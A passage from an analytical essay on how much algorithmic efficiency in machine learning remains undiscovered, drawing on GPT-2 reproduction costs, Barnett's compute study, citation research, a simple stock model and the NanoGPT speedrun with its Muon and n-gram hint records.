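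An earlier run by Karpathy helps show where the 600-fold saving came from. In July 2024 he reproduced GPT-2 for $672, in 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. He kept the original algorithm, so the 64-fold saving up to then came from better chips, better low-level software and better data. Measured by peak speed per dollar, the chips account for a factor of about 6, which leaves a factor of about 10 for software and data. The remaining 9-fold saving came in the next 18 months, with nanochat taking three hours on the same kind of machine because of a newer update rule, changes to the network and many small adjustments. This split is rough because Karpathy judged the two runs by different tests.

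That last factor is strong evidence against the view that small improvements hardly matter. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and each experiment at this scale costs less than a hundred dollars, yet people were still finding large savings seven years after its release. Some of these savings may be specific to small models, but they show that a model thousands of people had studied was still far from the best its training budget allowed.

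In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of special-purpose chips, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke estimated in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) that the modern chess program Stockfish could play at the same level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. By his estimate, better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 100, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. Newer chess programs that rely on neural networks did not adapt as well to slow machines.

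Hippke's result shows that the old hardware could have run a much better program, but not that anyone in 1994 could have written it. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing many thousands of games between versions of the program on volunteers' computers. Most changes affect the program's strength very little, so nobody could have told the good ones from the bad without that much computing power, even though the finished program needs little to run.

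### Many small ideas or a few large ones

If progress consists mostly of small improvements, anyone with enough time and experiments that need little compute can look for more. Thirteen new ideas that each gave a 1.2-fold gain would together give another tenfold gain if their effects multiplied fully. It would take about 19 if they overlapped as much as the steps from the LSTM to the modern Transformer did. Nanochat's recent gains suggest that such ideas still exist, at least for small models.

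If most progress comes from rare changes like the Transformer, there could be almost no unexploited ideas left, or there could be one that would improve efficiency by a factor of hundreds. One example in eleven years is not enough to tell which. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such ideas may stay hidden because finding them takes a lot of compute.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM appeared even in small experiments, where the Transformer needed only about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss for which the LSTM needed eight times as much. A good graphics card from 2012 could have run both experiments within hours, so a lack of compute did not hide the advantage. More compute made it larger. The correction to the balance between model size and training data is a better example of a gain that small runs conceal.

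If the gain came mainly from better data, how much of it could have come earlier depends on whether producing that data required a stronger model than existed at the time. The text that Karpathy used in 2024 is a borderline case. A Llama 3 model rated several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, and a small filter trained on those ratings was then applied to the rest. Llama 3 did not exist in 2019, but people could have rated the pages by hand, as OpenAI's labelers later judged 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning.

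## Why useful techniques were missed

The dates of a discovery rarely show why it came late. Neglect, insufficient compute and a missing prerequisite can all produce the same ten-year gap. In machine learning, researchers can often distinguish these causes by experiment, because each implies a different result.

### Three tests

Researchers neglected a technique only if an experiment they could have run at the time would have shown its benefit. Batch normalization meets this condition, because Ioffe and Szegedy's small demonstration would have taken about a week on an early-1990s workstation.

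If a technique was found late because researchers lacked the compute to see its benefit, that benefit should be tiny or absent in small runs and grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for a set of post-2017 changes to the Transformer by training models of several sizes with and without them. Old and new versions improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so a small run would have shown about the same gain as a large one. By contrast, the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data hardly beats the 2020 rule in small runs.

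Even when a technique helps in small runs, the gain can be hard to detect. In the team's small Transformers, the part of the loss above its floor fell with compute C as C^−0.093, so a technique worth a factor of 1.1 in compute lowers it by only 0.9%. Suppose that repeated runs typically differ by 1% because of their random starting weights. A researcher then needs about ten runs of each version before the difference reaches two standard errors. A twofold gain lowers the same quantity by 6% and would probably show up in a single pair of runs, but most of the individual gains the team measured were smaller than twofold.

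To test whether a technique depended on a missing prerequisite, researchers remove the suspected prerequisite and see whether the technique fails. Gandhi's team came close to this with Llama, which gained much less from reinforcement learning until they added text that showed checking and backtracking. A failure shows only that this version of the technique needs the prerequisite, because a substitute may exist. For example, people could have written Llama's examples by hand.

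An idea can also be feasible before it is useful. Crawford writes on The Roots of Progress that an invention won't happen without a market, even if it is technically possible. Compressing a Transformer's keys and values, for example, had little benefit while models handled only a few thousand tokens. Such a technique might seem neglected because a cheap experiment could have found it, so we also need to ask how useful it would have been at the time.

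### How much compute the discoveries took

Barnett's 2025 study provides the broadest evidence on how much compute such experiments need. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors, according to the models' technical reports. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every training run described in the paper that introduced it, sometimes using figures from the researchers themselves. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips they used, because testing a method for spreading training across many chips may require a large cluster for only a short time.

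Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Most of these were more efficient ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. The table lists some of the others. Its last column shows what the same compute would cost at the speed and $2-an-hour rental price of DeepSeek's V3 run, not what the researchers paid.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Cost at V3's speed and price |
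|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-efficient attention | 2021 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | $3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $65 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $220 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | $900 |
| Balancing experts without a penalty | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | $4,500 |
| Chinchilla rule for model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $170,000 |
| DeepSeek's many small experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $190,000 |
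| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $250,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta's version) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $630,000 |

Exactly half of the innovations used less than 10²¹ FLOP, or about $1,600 at that price. Barnett wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. He found that either a cap at GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

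The cheapest technique in the table seems to have been neglected. The usual way to compute attention stores a weight for every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. In December 2021, four and a half years after the Transformer, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google published a way to get the same result while storing only a small part of the weights at a time. Their experiments took about as much compute as $3 would buy in 2024. Less than six months later, a university group published FlashAttention, a fast version for graphics chips. The delay mattered less than its length suggests, because most early Transformers handled only 500 to 1,000 tokens, so saving memory was less important.

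The compute used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. The remaining ideas may need larger experiments, or researchers may use whatever machines they have. Barnett's data partly support the second explanation, because groups with faster hardware also used more operations. A paper can also use far more compute than its discovery required. For example, Porian's team later arrived at the Chinchilla rule with about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 300 times less than DeepMind had used.

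Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed and preliminary ones. A hundred failures the size of the RMSNorm experiments would cost only about $22,000, but a hundred the size of DeepSeek's experiments with many small experts would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as V3's pre-training. For techniques that need such large experiments, finding out which idea works may take most of the compute.

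The totals also leave out later tests at full scale and the earlier research each innovation built on. The list omits innovations that companies used only in their closed models, as well as later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. It also favors the developers' own work, since DeepSeek produced 5 of the 17 innovations listed for V3. Because Barnett did not measure gains, the Transformer counts no more than a tool for splitting text into tokens. His study is good evidence that many useful experiments needed little compute, but it doesn't show when each idea first became feasible or how much of the field's progress came from such experiments.

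### Research that follows the hardware

Some ideas lose out because they don't suit the machines of their time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were slow at this because they had to move the numbers to and from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips were much better suited to it because they can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

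Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel machines. Companies and governments built some, but most were designed for programs that applied logical rules, then the dominant approach to AI. Chips made for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for repeated redesigns. The available software also made neural networks harder to work on. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules, while neural networks mostly had to be written in lower-level languages such as C++.

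Hooker thinks this could happen again as chips become more specialized. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. If a new design needs half as many operations as a Transformer but runs them at a tenth of the speed, training takes five times as long and the design looks like a failure.

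An idea held back by slow performance on existing chips is part of an algorithmic overhang if better low-level code can make it fast on them, as DeepSeek's scheduling did for mixtures of experts, but not if it needs a new kind of chip. Nobody knows how many such ideas of either kind there are, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her hardware explanation also fits simple techniques such as ReLU and normalization less well than it fits neural networks as a whole, because these techniques run well on ordinary processors.

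### Failed attempts, credit and secrecy

Researchers can abandon good ideas even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is good, that 70% of good ideas fail their first test because some setting is wrong, and that nearly all bad ideas fail too. After one failure, the chance that an idea is good falls from 1% to about 0.7%, so the researcher is right to try something else. But if everyone does this, the field drops 70% of its good ideas. If each new choice of settings gave a good idea the same 30% chance of success, ten attempts per idea would find 97% of the good ones, but would also require ten times as many tests of bad ideas. PPO could easily have been misjudged in this way, since it did much worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison until the team tuned one setting.

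The way researchers earn credit prevents duplication, but it also gives them little reward for retesting an old idea with better settings or on a larger machine. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, that academics give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, so researchers try to avoid projects that someone has already done.

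Reviewers may also prefer an elaborate new method to a one-line change, though the evidence for this in AI is mostly anecdotal. Highway networks, which use learned gates, came before the simpler residual connection, but only by seven months, and the paper on residual connections became one of the most cited in science. Simplicity probably hurts an idea only until someone gets a striking result with it. *Delayed Recognition* lists other suggested causes of resistance to new ideas in science, including information overload, weak promotion by authors, conflict with existing theory and authors' low standing.

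Companies can also keep their findings secret, as OpenAI did with o1's training method. Past wars give some idea of what happens when researchers cannot learn from one another. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew further apart until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied in depth.

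Secrets in AI have not lasted nearly as long. Engineers move between companies, and DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning models four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. But secrecy makes discovery dates less reliable. If one company has used a technique privately for two years, outsiders will date the discovery two years too late and may mistake the gap for neglect. Secrecy also means that some ideas missing from public research are already in use privately.

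### Potter's study of 190 inventions

Evidence from other technologies suggests that long delays are unusual. For a 2026 study, Brian Potter gave Claude a list of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, and the study found that most could not have come earlier. He had compiled the list for an earlier article, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which includes only those with a profound and lasting effect. Besides the few very late cases, Marginal Revolution lists the Jacquard loom and canning as quite late. Tabarrok concludes that people tend to invent useful technologies soon after they become possible, which he finds reassuring.

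The study relies on a language model's estimates of when each invention became feasible, which are much weaker evidence than working replicas. A model learns from histories that explain why an invention appeared when it did, and it may treat those explanations as firm constraints. This would make the delay between feasibility and invention look shorter than it was. The model may also overlook an obscure part, as Crawford did with the bicycle's ball bearings, which would make the delay look longer. Potter published the prompt and the full answers, so historians can check individual cases.

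The list is also biased toward inventions that can be dated to a single moment. Famous inventions, unlike most improvements to AI training, usually solved problems that many people cared about.

### Ideas that several people find at once

If several people find an idea independently at about the same time, it had probably not been available for long. Potter found in an earlier article that 105 of the 190 inventions involved more than one effort, even if the other was only an earlier description of a workable design. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate of multiple efforts did not change much between 1800 and 1970.

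Ordinary ideas are much less likely than important ones to have a second discoverer. Clancy estimates that a typical scientific project has a 2% to 3% chance that someone else will publish the same result first. Suppose that a researcher drops such a project and the chance that someone else completes it stays at that level every year. The probability that nobody has completed it after 20 years would be between 54% and 67%, and the average wait would be 33 to 50 years. At 10% a year, Clancy's illustration for an important idea, the probability would be 12% and the average wait 10 years.

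These long waits are rough extrapolations, but there is better evidence that researchers crowd around problems that already look important. In a shared database of structural biology results, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those that turn out to be important but do not look it beforehand. ReLU and normalization fit this description well. A field can therefore find its obviously important ideas quickly and still miss many modest ones for decades.

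Citation data cover more discoveries but are harder to interpret. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the papers it had built on. They treated papers that displaced the same earlier one as multiple versions of a breakthrough. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but two papers can displace the same earlier paper without containing the same idea.

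The measure they used can also miss simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that, in an extreme case, one citation between two such papers can move a paper's score from the top of the scale to the bottom. Kim and colleagues developed a different measure and looked at the ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most. All ten reported discoveries that several groups had made independently or that one group had published in two parts. So simultaneous discovery may be more common than the older measure suggests. Neither study estimates how long an idea had been feasible before people found it.

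### Papers recognized decades late

Scientists sometimes publish an idea that others then ignore for decades. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how common this is among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from the number of citations in its first year to the number in its best year, m. If ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t and c_t is the actual number of citations, the paper's score is

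B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t)/max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to m

A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10 scores 90. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper that became popular in 2002.

Ke and colleagues concluded that late recognition is not exceptional, because their scores for it formed a continuous range with no gap between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which are papers recognized late. Earlier researchers had used fixed thresholds and found only 1.3 such papers in 10,000, according to *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*. The two results are compatible, since extreme cases can be rare even if milder delays are common. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were about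 applications.

The late interest often came from other fields. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. This suggests that some neglect would not be fixed by more effort within a field, because the people who need an idea may not read the journals that contain it.

But a paper can be cited late without having been neglected. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958, and it became widely cited in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene and chemists wanted ways to make it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method for drawing random samples, also has a high score for delayed citation, probably because it was of limited use until computers became fast and cheap. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis became widely cited in 2002,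 but statisticians had used the method for decades while citing other works. Citations depend on credit as well as use, so this delay is not evidence that anyone lacked the method.

### Classifying the main cases

The table applies the three tests to the main AI cases and gives the main reason for each delay. Confidence is highest where someone has run the relevant experiment or where its cost is easy to calculate. Normalization is the clearest example of long neglect, though a lack of data and fast computers would have limited its benefit in the 1990s. Neglect probably delayed larger gains, such as those from reasoning, by no more than about two years.

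| Technique | Main explanation | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions (ReLU) | Neglect from the late 1990s, compute gating before that | An affordable test would have shown a gain, but a small one | Medium |
| Normalization | Neglect | A small network of the early 1990s would have shown a clear gain | High |
| Residual connections | Compute gating | They hardly help shallow networks, and very deep ones were unaffordable | High |
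| Compute-optimal allocation | Neglect for about two years | A correct study needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, though the error cost little in smaller runs | High |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | Missing prerequisite (a capable base model that could handle long texts), then at most about 18 months of neglect and development | The method failed on DeepSeek's early small models, but nobody has published a test on a base model from 2022 or 2023 | Medium for the prerequisite, low for its date |
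| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | Neglect by some large companies | Google had shown the basic idea in large language models by 2017, and Meta still chose a simpler design in 2024 | Medium |
| DeepSeek's 8-bit training and latent attention | Missing prerequisites (chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic, and models that handled long texts) | DeepSeek used both within about two years of the time they became worthwhile | Medium |

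## How large the stock of undiscovered improvements could be

The delays in these cases range from a few months to about twenty years. Estimating how many ideas remain undiscovered from these delays requires a model of how ideas become available to find and how fast researchers find them.

### A simple model of the stock

As an illustration, suppose that b useful ideas become feasible each year and that researchers find waiting ideas at a rate h per idea per year. The stock S then changes at the rate

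dS/dt = b − hS

The stock of undiscovered improvements, S, levels off when ideas are discovered as fast as new ones arrive. If b ideas arrive each year and each is discovered at a rate of h per year, this happens at S = b/h. The average wait is 1/h years, so this is a form of Little's law, which says that the stock equals the arrival rate times the average wait. For example, if five ideas arrive each year and wait four years on average, the stock is twenty. Nobody has measured b or h for AI.

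The total gain available from undiscovered ideas matters more than the number of ideas. If gains multiply, the same model applies to their logarithms. When methods improve g-fold a year and the ideas behind the gains remain undiscovered for w years on average, the ideas in the stock would together improve methods by a factor of gʷ. The table uses three published rates of improvement. The lowest, for core training methods since 2018, comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The other two are Ho and colleagues' estimates for language model loss and for general benchmarks.

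| Yearly improvement | Stock if ideas wait 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 1,300 |

The largest figures are probably much too high, because gains overlap and the faster rates include gains from better data. But the estimates do vary widely, so a modest disagreement about past progress becomes an enormous one about the stock of undiscovered improvements.

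The average wait also doesn't show how many of the undiscovered ideas are hard. Suppose that four of the five ideas each year are easy and wait one year, while the fifth is hard and waits sixteen. The average is still four years and the stock is still twenty ideas, but sixteen of them are hard.

Observed delays leave out undiscovered ideas, so estimates of the remaining stock based on them can be far too low. Suppose five ideas became feasible in each of the past ten years, and ideas wait an average of twenty years to be discovered. Researchers will have found about 11 of the 50 ideas, after an average delay of only three years, since none could have waited more than ten. Multiplying 1.1 discoveries a year by three years gives an estimate of about three undiscovered ideas, when there are about 39.

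Generalizing from famous cases causes the opposite error. If waits average four years and vary at random in the way the model assumes, the longest of 50 waits will average about 18 years. Anyone who treats the longest wait as typical will overestimate the stock more than fourfold.

### Two schools of thought

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also describes an old debate about how much people usually leave undiscovered. One school holds that people who try to do something with machine learning soon come close to the best that their data and hardware allow, unless the paradigm changes and they start doing something different. The other school expects that at any time there are a great many undiscovered ideas, which would take thousands of person-years to find and would together bring orders of magnitude of improvement.

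Byrnes leans towards the first school, which he loosely associates with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano imagined giving graduate students from 1990 the computers, software tools and data of 2017, along with a large budget. He thought it plausible that 20 good students could nearly match the best methods of 2017 within three years. That would be 60 person-years of work to replace almost three decades of research. Nobody can run this experiment, but the Lugano group's success with simple, old network designs on fast graphics chips is a small piece of evidence for his view.

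The best evidence for the first school is that little improvement remains once a few large advances are excluded. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correct balance of model size and data, core training methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018. He divides nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2 into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. These are guesses, and he admits he has no experience training language models.

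Engineering gains also have a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. A commenter on the essay listed the share that several large training runs achieved: 30% for an early NVIDIA system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. A developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 this way. Engineers work hard just to stay at 40%, because larger clusters spend more time moving data between chips.

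Members of the second school can reply that nobody has counted most of the small improvements. The same commenter pointed out that Byrnes had relied on tests of about six techniques, while recent models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot use many others. Hans Gundlach, who led those tests, answered that they were meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023. Byrnes then raised his own estimate, which had been three- to fivefold, to tenfold, so a few overlooked techniques are enough to change such totals.

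The commenter's other example, DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, was weaker. Gopher matched two public model families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of their compute, and nothing in its paper obviously explained why. Byrnes suspected the data, since DeepMind's collection had about 20 times as much text from books. If he is right, Gopher's advantage came from text that others could not get, and so does not count towards an overhang.

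Older fields give some support to both schools. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) summarizes a study of many kinds of algorithms over several decades. On very large problems, close to half had hardly improved. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter in less than a year on average. So a field can be near its ceiling for decades or have a great deal left to find, and we can't tell which from the fact that many capable people work on it.

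Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a change of paradigm. The best language models of early 2017 used LSTMs, and the Transformer that replaced them later that year ran on the same chips and learned from the same text. If the Transformer was an ordinary improvement, researchers had been far from the best results they could have achieved. If it was a new paradigm, the first school's claim still holds, but it no longer implies that the stock is small, because another new paradigm could also be undiscovered. Christiano's thought experiment has a similar limitation, since students who caught up with 2017 would have matched the best known methods rather than the best possible ones.

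### The brain as a proof that better learning exists

The human brain shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a person becomes a skilled adult after thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) with about 10²³ FLOP. That is a third of GPT-3's training compute and a thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. By the same estimate, a single H100 chip has the raw speed of about ten brains.

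The difference in data is larger. Someone who read or heard 50,000 words a day for 30 years would encounter about 550 million words. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 27,000 times as many.

The brain is unlikely to be the best possible design. Its cells are noisy, its memory is limited, and it devotes much of its capacity to sight and other senses. It also cannot combine the experience of thousands of copies, as a training program can. Guesses about how much further software could improve at work such as coding and engineering range from a factor of 100 to 10 million.

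All these figures depend on an uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain does. Published estimates span at least 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At the low end, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run uses 10,000 times as much compute as a person's brain does in its first thirty years, and at the high end the two are equal. The gap in data doesn't depend on this estimate, but counting words leaves out everything a child learns by seeing, touching and moving.

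Evolution also supplied part of what the brain uses to learn. The human genome contains about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is less than a gigabyte. That is far too little to store what an adult knows, but plenty for an excellent learning procedure and a good initial arrangement of the brain. Evolution found that procedure by testing vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. If researchers needed a search on anything like that scale, the brain's method would be out of their reach even though it is possible. The method might also suit neurons much better than chips, which store data and compute on it in separate places.

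Estimates of the remaining distance to the limits deserve little weight. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers software and hardware, but its introduction describes it as a rough research note and expresses low confidence in its methods and conclusions. Gains beyond the brain's level are the hardest to estimate, because the only available method is to ask knowledgeable people to guess the size of improvements that nobody has made. Although the brain is good evidence that a ceiling isn't close, it is poor evidence about how many of the steps towards that ceiling researchers could find with today's computers.

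### The NanoGPT speedrun

More direct evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the contest's home page, sets the target at a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 4%. In May 2024, Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Contestants may change almost anything except the streams of training and test text, and they must submit enough runs to show that a record isn't luck.

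The time fell below three minutes in January 2025 and to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. On October 28, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a record of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the starting point. The table lists the largest steps, several of which combined many changes.

| Change | Date | Time before and after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding of word positions | June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 1.43 |
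| Muon, a new update rule | October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 1.26 |
| Squared ReLU, new initialization and other changes to the network | October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 1.47 |
| Extra skip connections, a cap on output scores | November 2024 | 10.8 to 8.2 minutes | 1.32 |
| A faster attention routine that allows much longer texts | November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 1.43 |
| More 8-bit arithmetic, a large lookup table, a cheaper loss calculation and other changes | 2026 | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.69 |
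| Hints from a table of word sequences | October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 5.95 |

Much of the early progress came from catching up with existing techniques. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup, by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. Other developers already had the imported techniques, so the adaptations and inventions, which multiply to about 4.8, are a fairer measure of what the field had missed. That figure still omits ideas that contestants tried and dropped.

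Most of the speedup came from better learning, not from running the same training faster. By early 2025 the contest's program reached the target with 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction, while training time had fallen 15-fold. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate the FLOP used in the record runs up to early 2026, and also found that reductions in FLOP closely tracked reductions in time. Byrnes's ceiling on engineering gains therefore doesn't explain away the result.

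### Muon and its forerunners

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. An ordinary update rule such as Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Muon treats all the weights of a layer as one matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix G, which has the decomposition

G = USVᵀ

The columns of U and V describe independent directions of change, and the singular values on the diagonal of S give their strengths. Usually a few strong directions dominate the update. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength.

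Computing the decomposition exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales G so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each round replaces every singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, starting values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are all close to 0.70, so a direction that began a hundred times weaker than another ends up almost as strong. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly, and Jordan reports that it adds less than 2% to the running time.

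The ingredients were old. The formula belongs to a family of methods that dates back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz on inverting matrices. In 2018 Vineet Gupta and colleagues published Shampoo, an update rule that also treats the weights as a matrix but needs slower and more precise calculations. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that a simplified Shampoo amounts to replacing G with UVᵀ, and suggested computing UVᵀ with a formula like Schulz's. Bernstein sent a draft to Keller Jordan, who runs the contest. Jordan and others then worked out the details by experiment, many of them in an earlier contest on small images.

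The experiments needed little compute. The contest's original 45-minute run used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $12 of chip time at $2 an hour, and a good graphics chip from 2018 could have done it in two or three days. The Transformer and Shampoo both existed by then, so Muon became feasible around 2018, about six years before it appeared. Neglect seems the best explanation for the delay, although someone still had to see the link between two distant pieces of mathematics.

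Most estimates of Muon's efficiency gain fall between 1.3-fold and 2-fold. The first record set with Muon was 1.26 times as fast as the previous one, and Jordan credits it with a 1.5-fold saving in training data. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that reorganizes the contest's code for cleaner comparisons, trained the same tuned Transformer 1.68 times as fast with Muon as with Adam (6 minutes 7 seconds versus 10 minutes 15 seconds).

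### Whether the gains are slowing

For more than a year, the contest seemed to be running out of large improvements. The record time fell 15-fold in the first eight months but only about twofold in the next fourteen. It stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and then, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts, contestants started finding many small speedups again. Many of these had not been published outside the contest. From January 2025 to April 2026, no single record cut the time by more than 8%.

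The work needed for each gain stayed roughly constant as the record time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In July, METR (2026) estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's reading of the code. The contestants felt that ideas were getting harder to find, but better tools and intuition made up for this. Original ideas took about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as borrowed ones, and most of the time went into ideas that failed.

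Contestants set all the records up to April 2026 in roughly 1,650 hours of work, less than one person-year. That figure is very uncertain and excludes the research behind the techniques they borrowed, but it suggests that too few people were looking for improvements. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chip time across all their records.

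Then the two largest speedups of the contest came within months. Herman Brunborg noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle during training. He used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, listing which tokens most often followed each short sequence. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The table can store sentences that appear only once or twice in the training text, which a small network can't memorize. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other repeated texts, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, though most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases.

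Counting word sequences is one of the oldest methods of language modeling, and the idle processors had been available since the contest began. Yet about forty people set nearly 100 records over 29 months without using the processors for this. This is the strongest evidence in the contest for the second school. A forecast based on the steady 1% gains of 2025 would have missed this gain, so a long run of small improvements does not reliably show that only small ones remain.

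### Whether the gains carry over to large models

Muon carries over to large models. Moonshot used a version of it to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, and the developer of GLM-4.5 also adopted it, as METR notes. Experiments that cost a few dollars each led to a gain of around 1.5-fold, which is worth millions of dollars at that scale.

The other gains are less certain. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the contest's program up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. That made it about 2.5 times cheaper, while the contest's record at the time was about 3.5 times faster than its starting point. Some of the advantage may have disappeared with scale, although the two comparisons use different measures. Jordan expects a few techniques, such as the cap on output scores, to stop working in much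 larger models. Some later records also depend on details of the contest, such as the typical length of documents in FineWeb.

The hints are the hardest to judge. They help so much partly because the network trains for only a few seconds, on a small part of the text in the table. A large model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned most common phrases, so hints would probably help it far less. Lookup tables may still have some value in large models, since DeepSeek has developed one called Engram, which helped inspire an earlier record in the contest.

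A second contest suggests that large savings are common wherever few people have looked. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a speedrun for models that make predictions from tables of data, in which training time on one chip fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, a factor of 81. But the starting programs in both contests were simple and not heavily tuned. The companies that train the largest models already use many of the techniques that contestants imported, and have paid large teams to find others. An 81-fold or 400-fold speedup in a contest therefore doesn't show how many improvements remain undiscovered at the frontier. Muon is better evidence, because those companies had every reason to look for such a rule, and the public version still improved on what at least two of them were using.

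## What automated researchers have found so far

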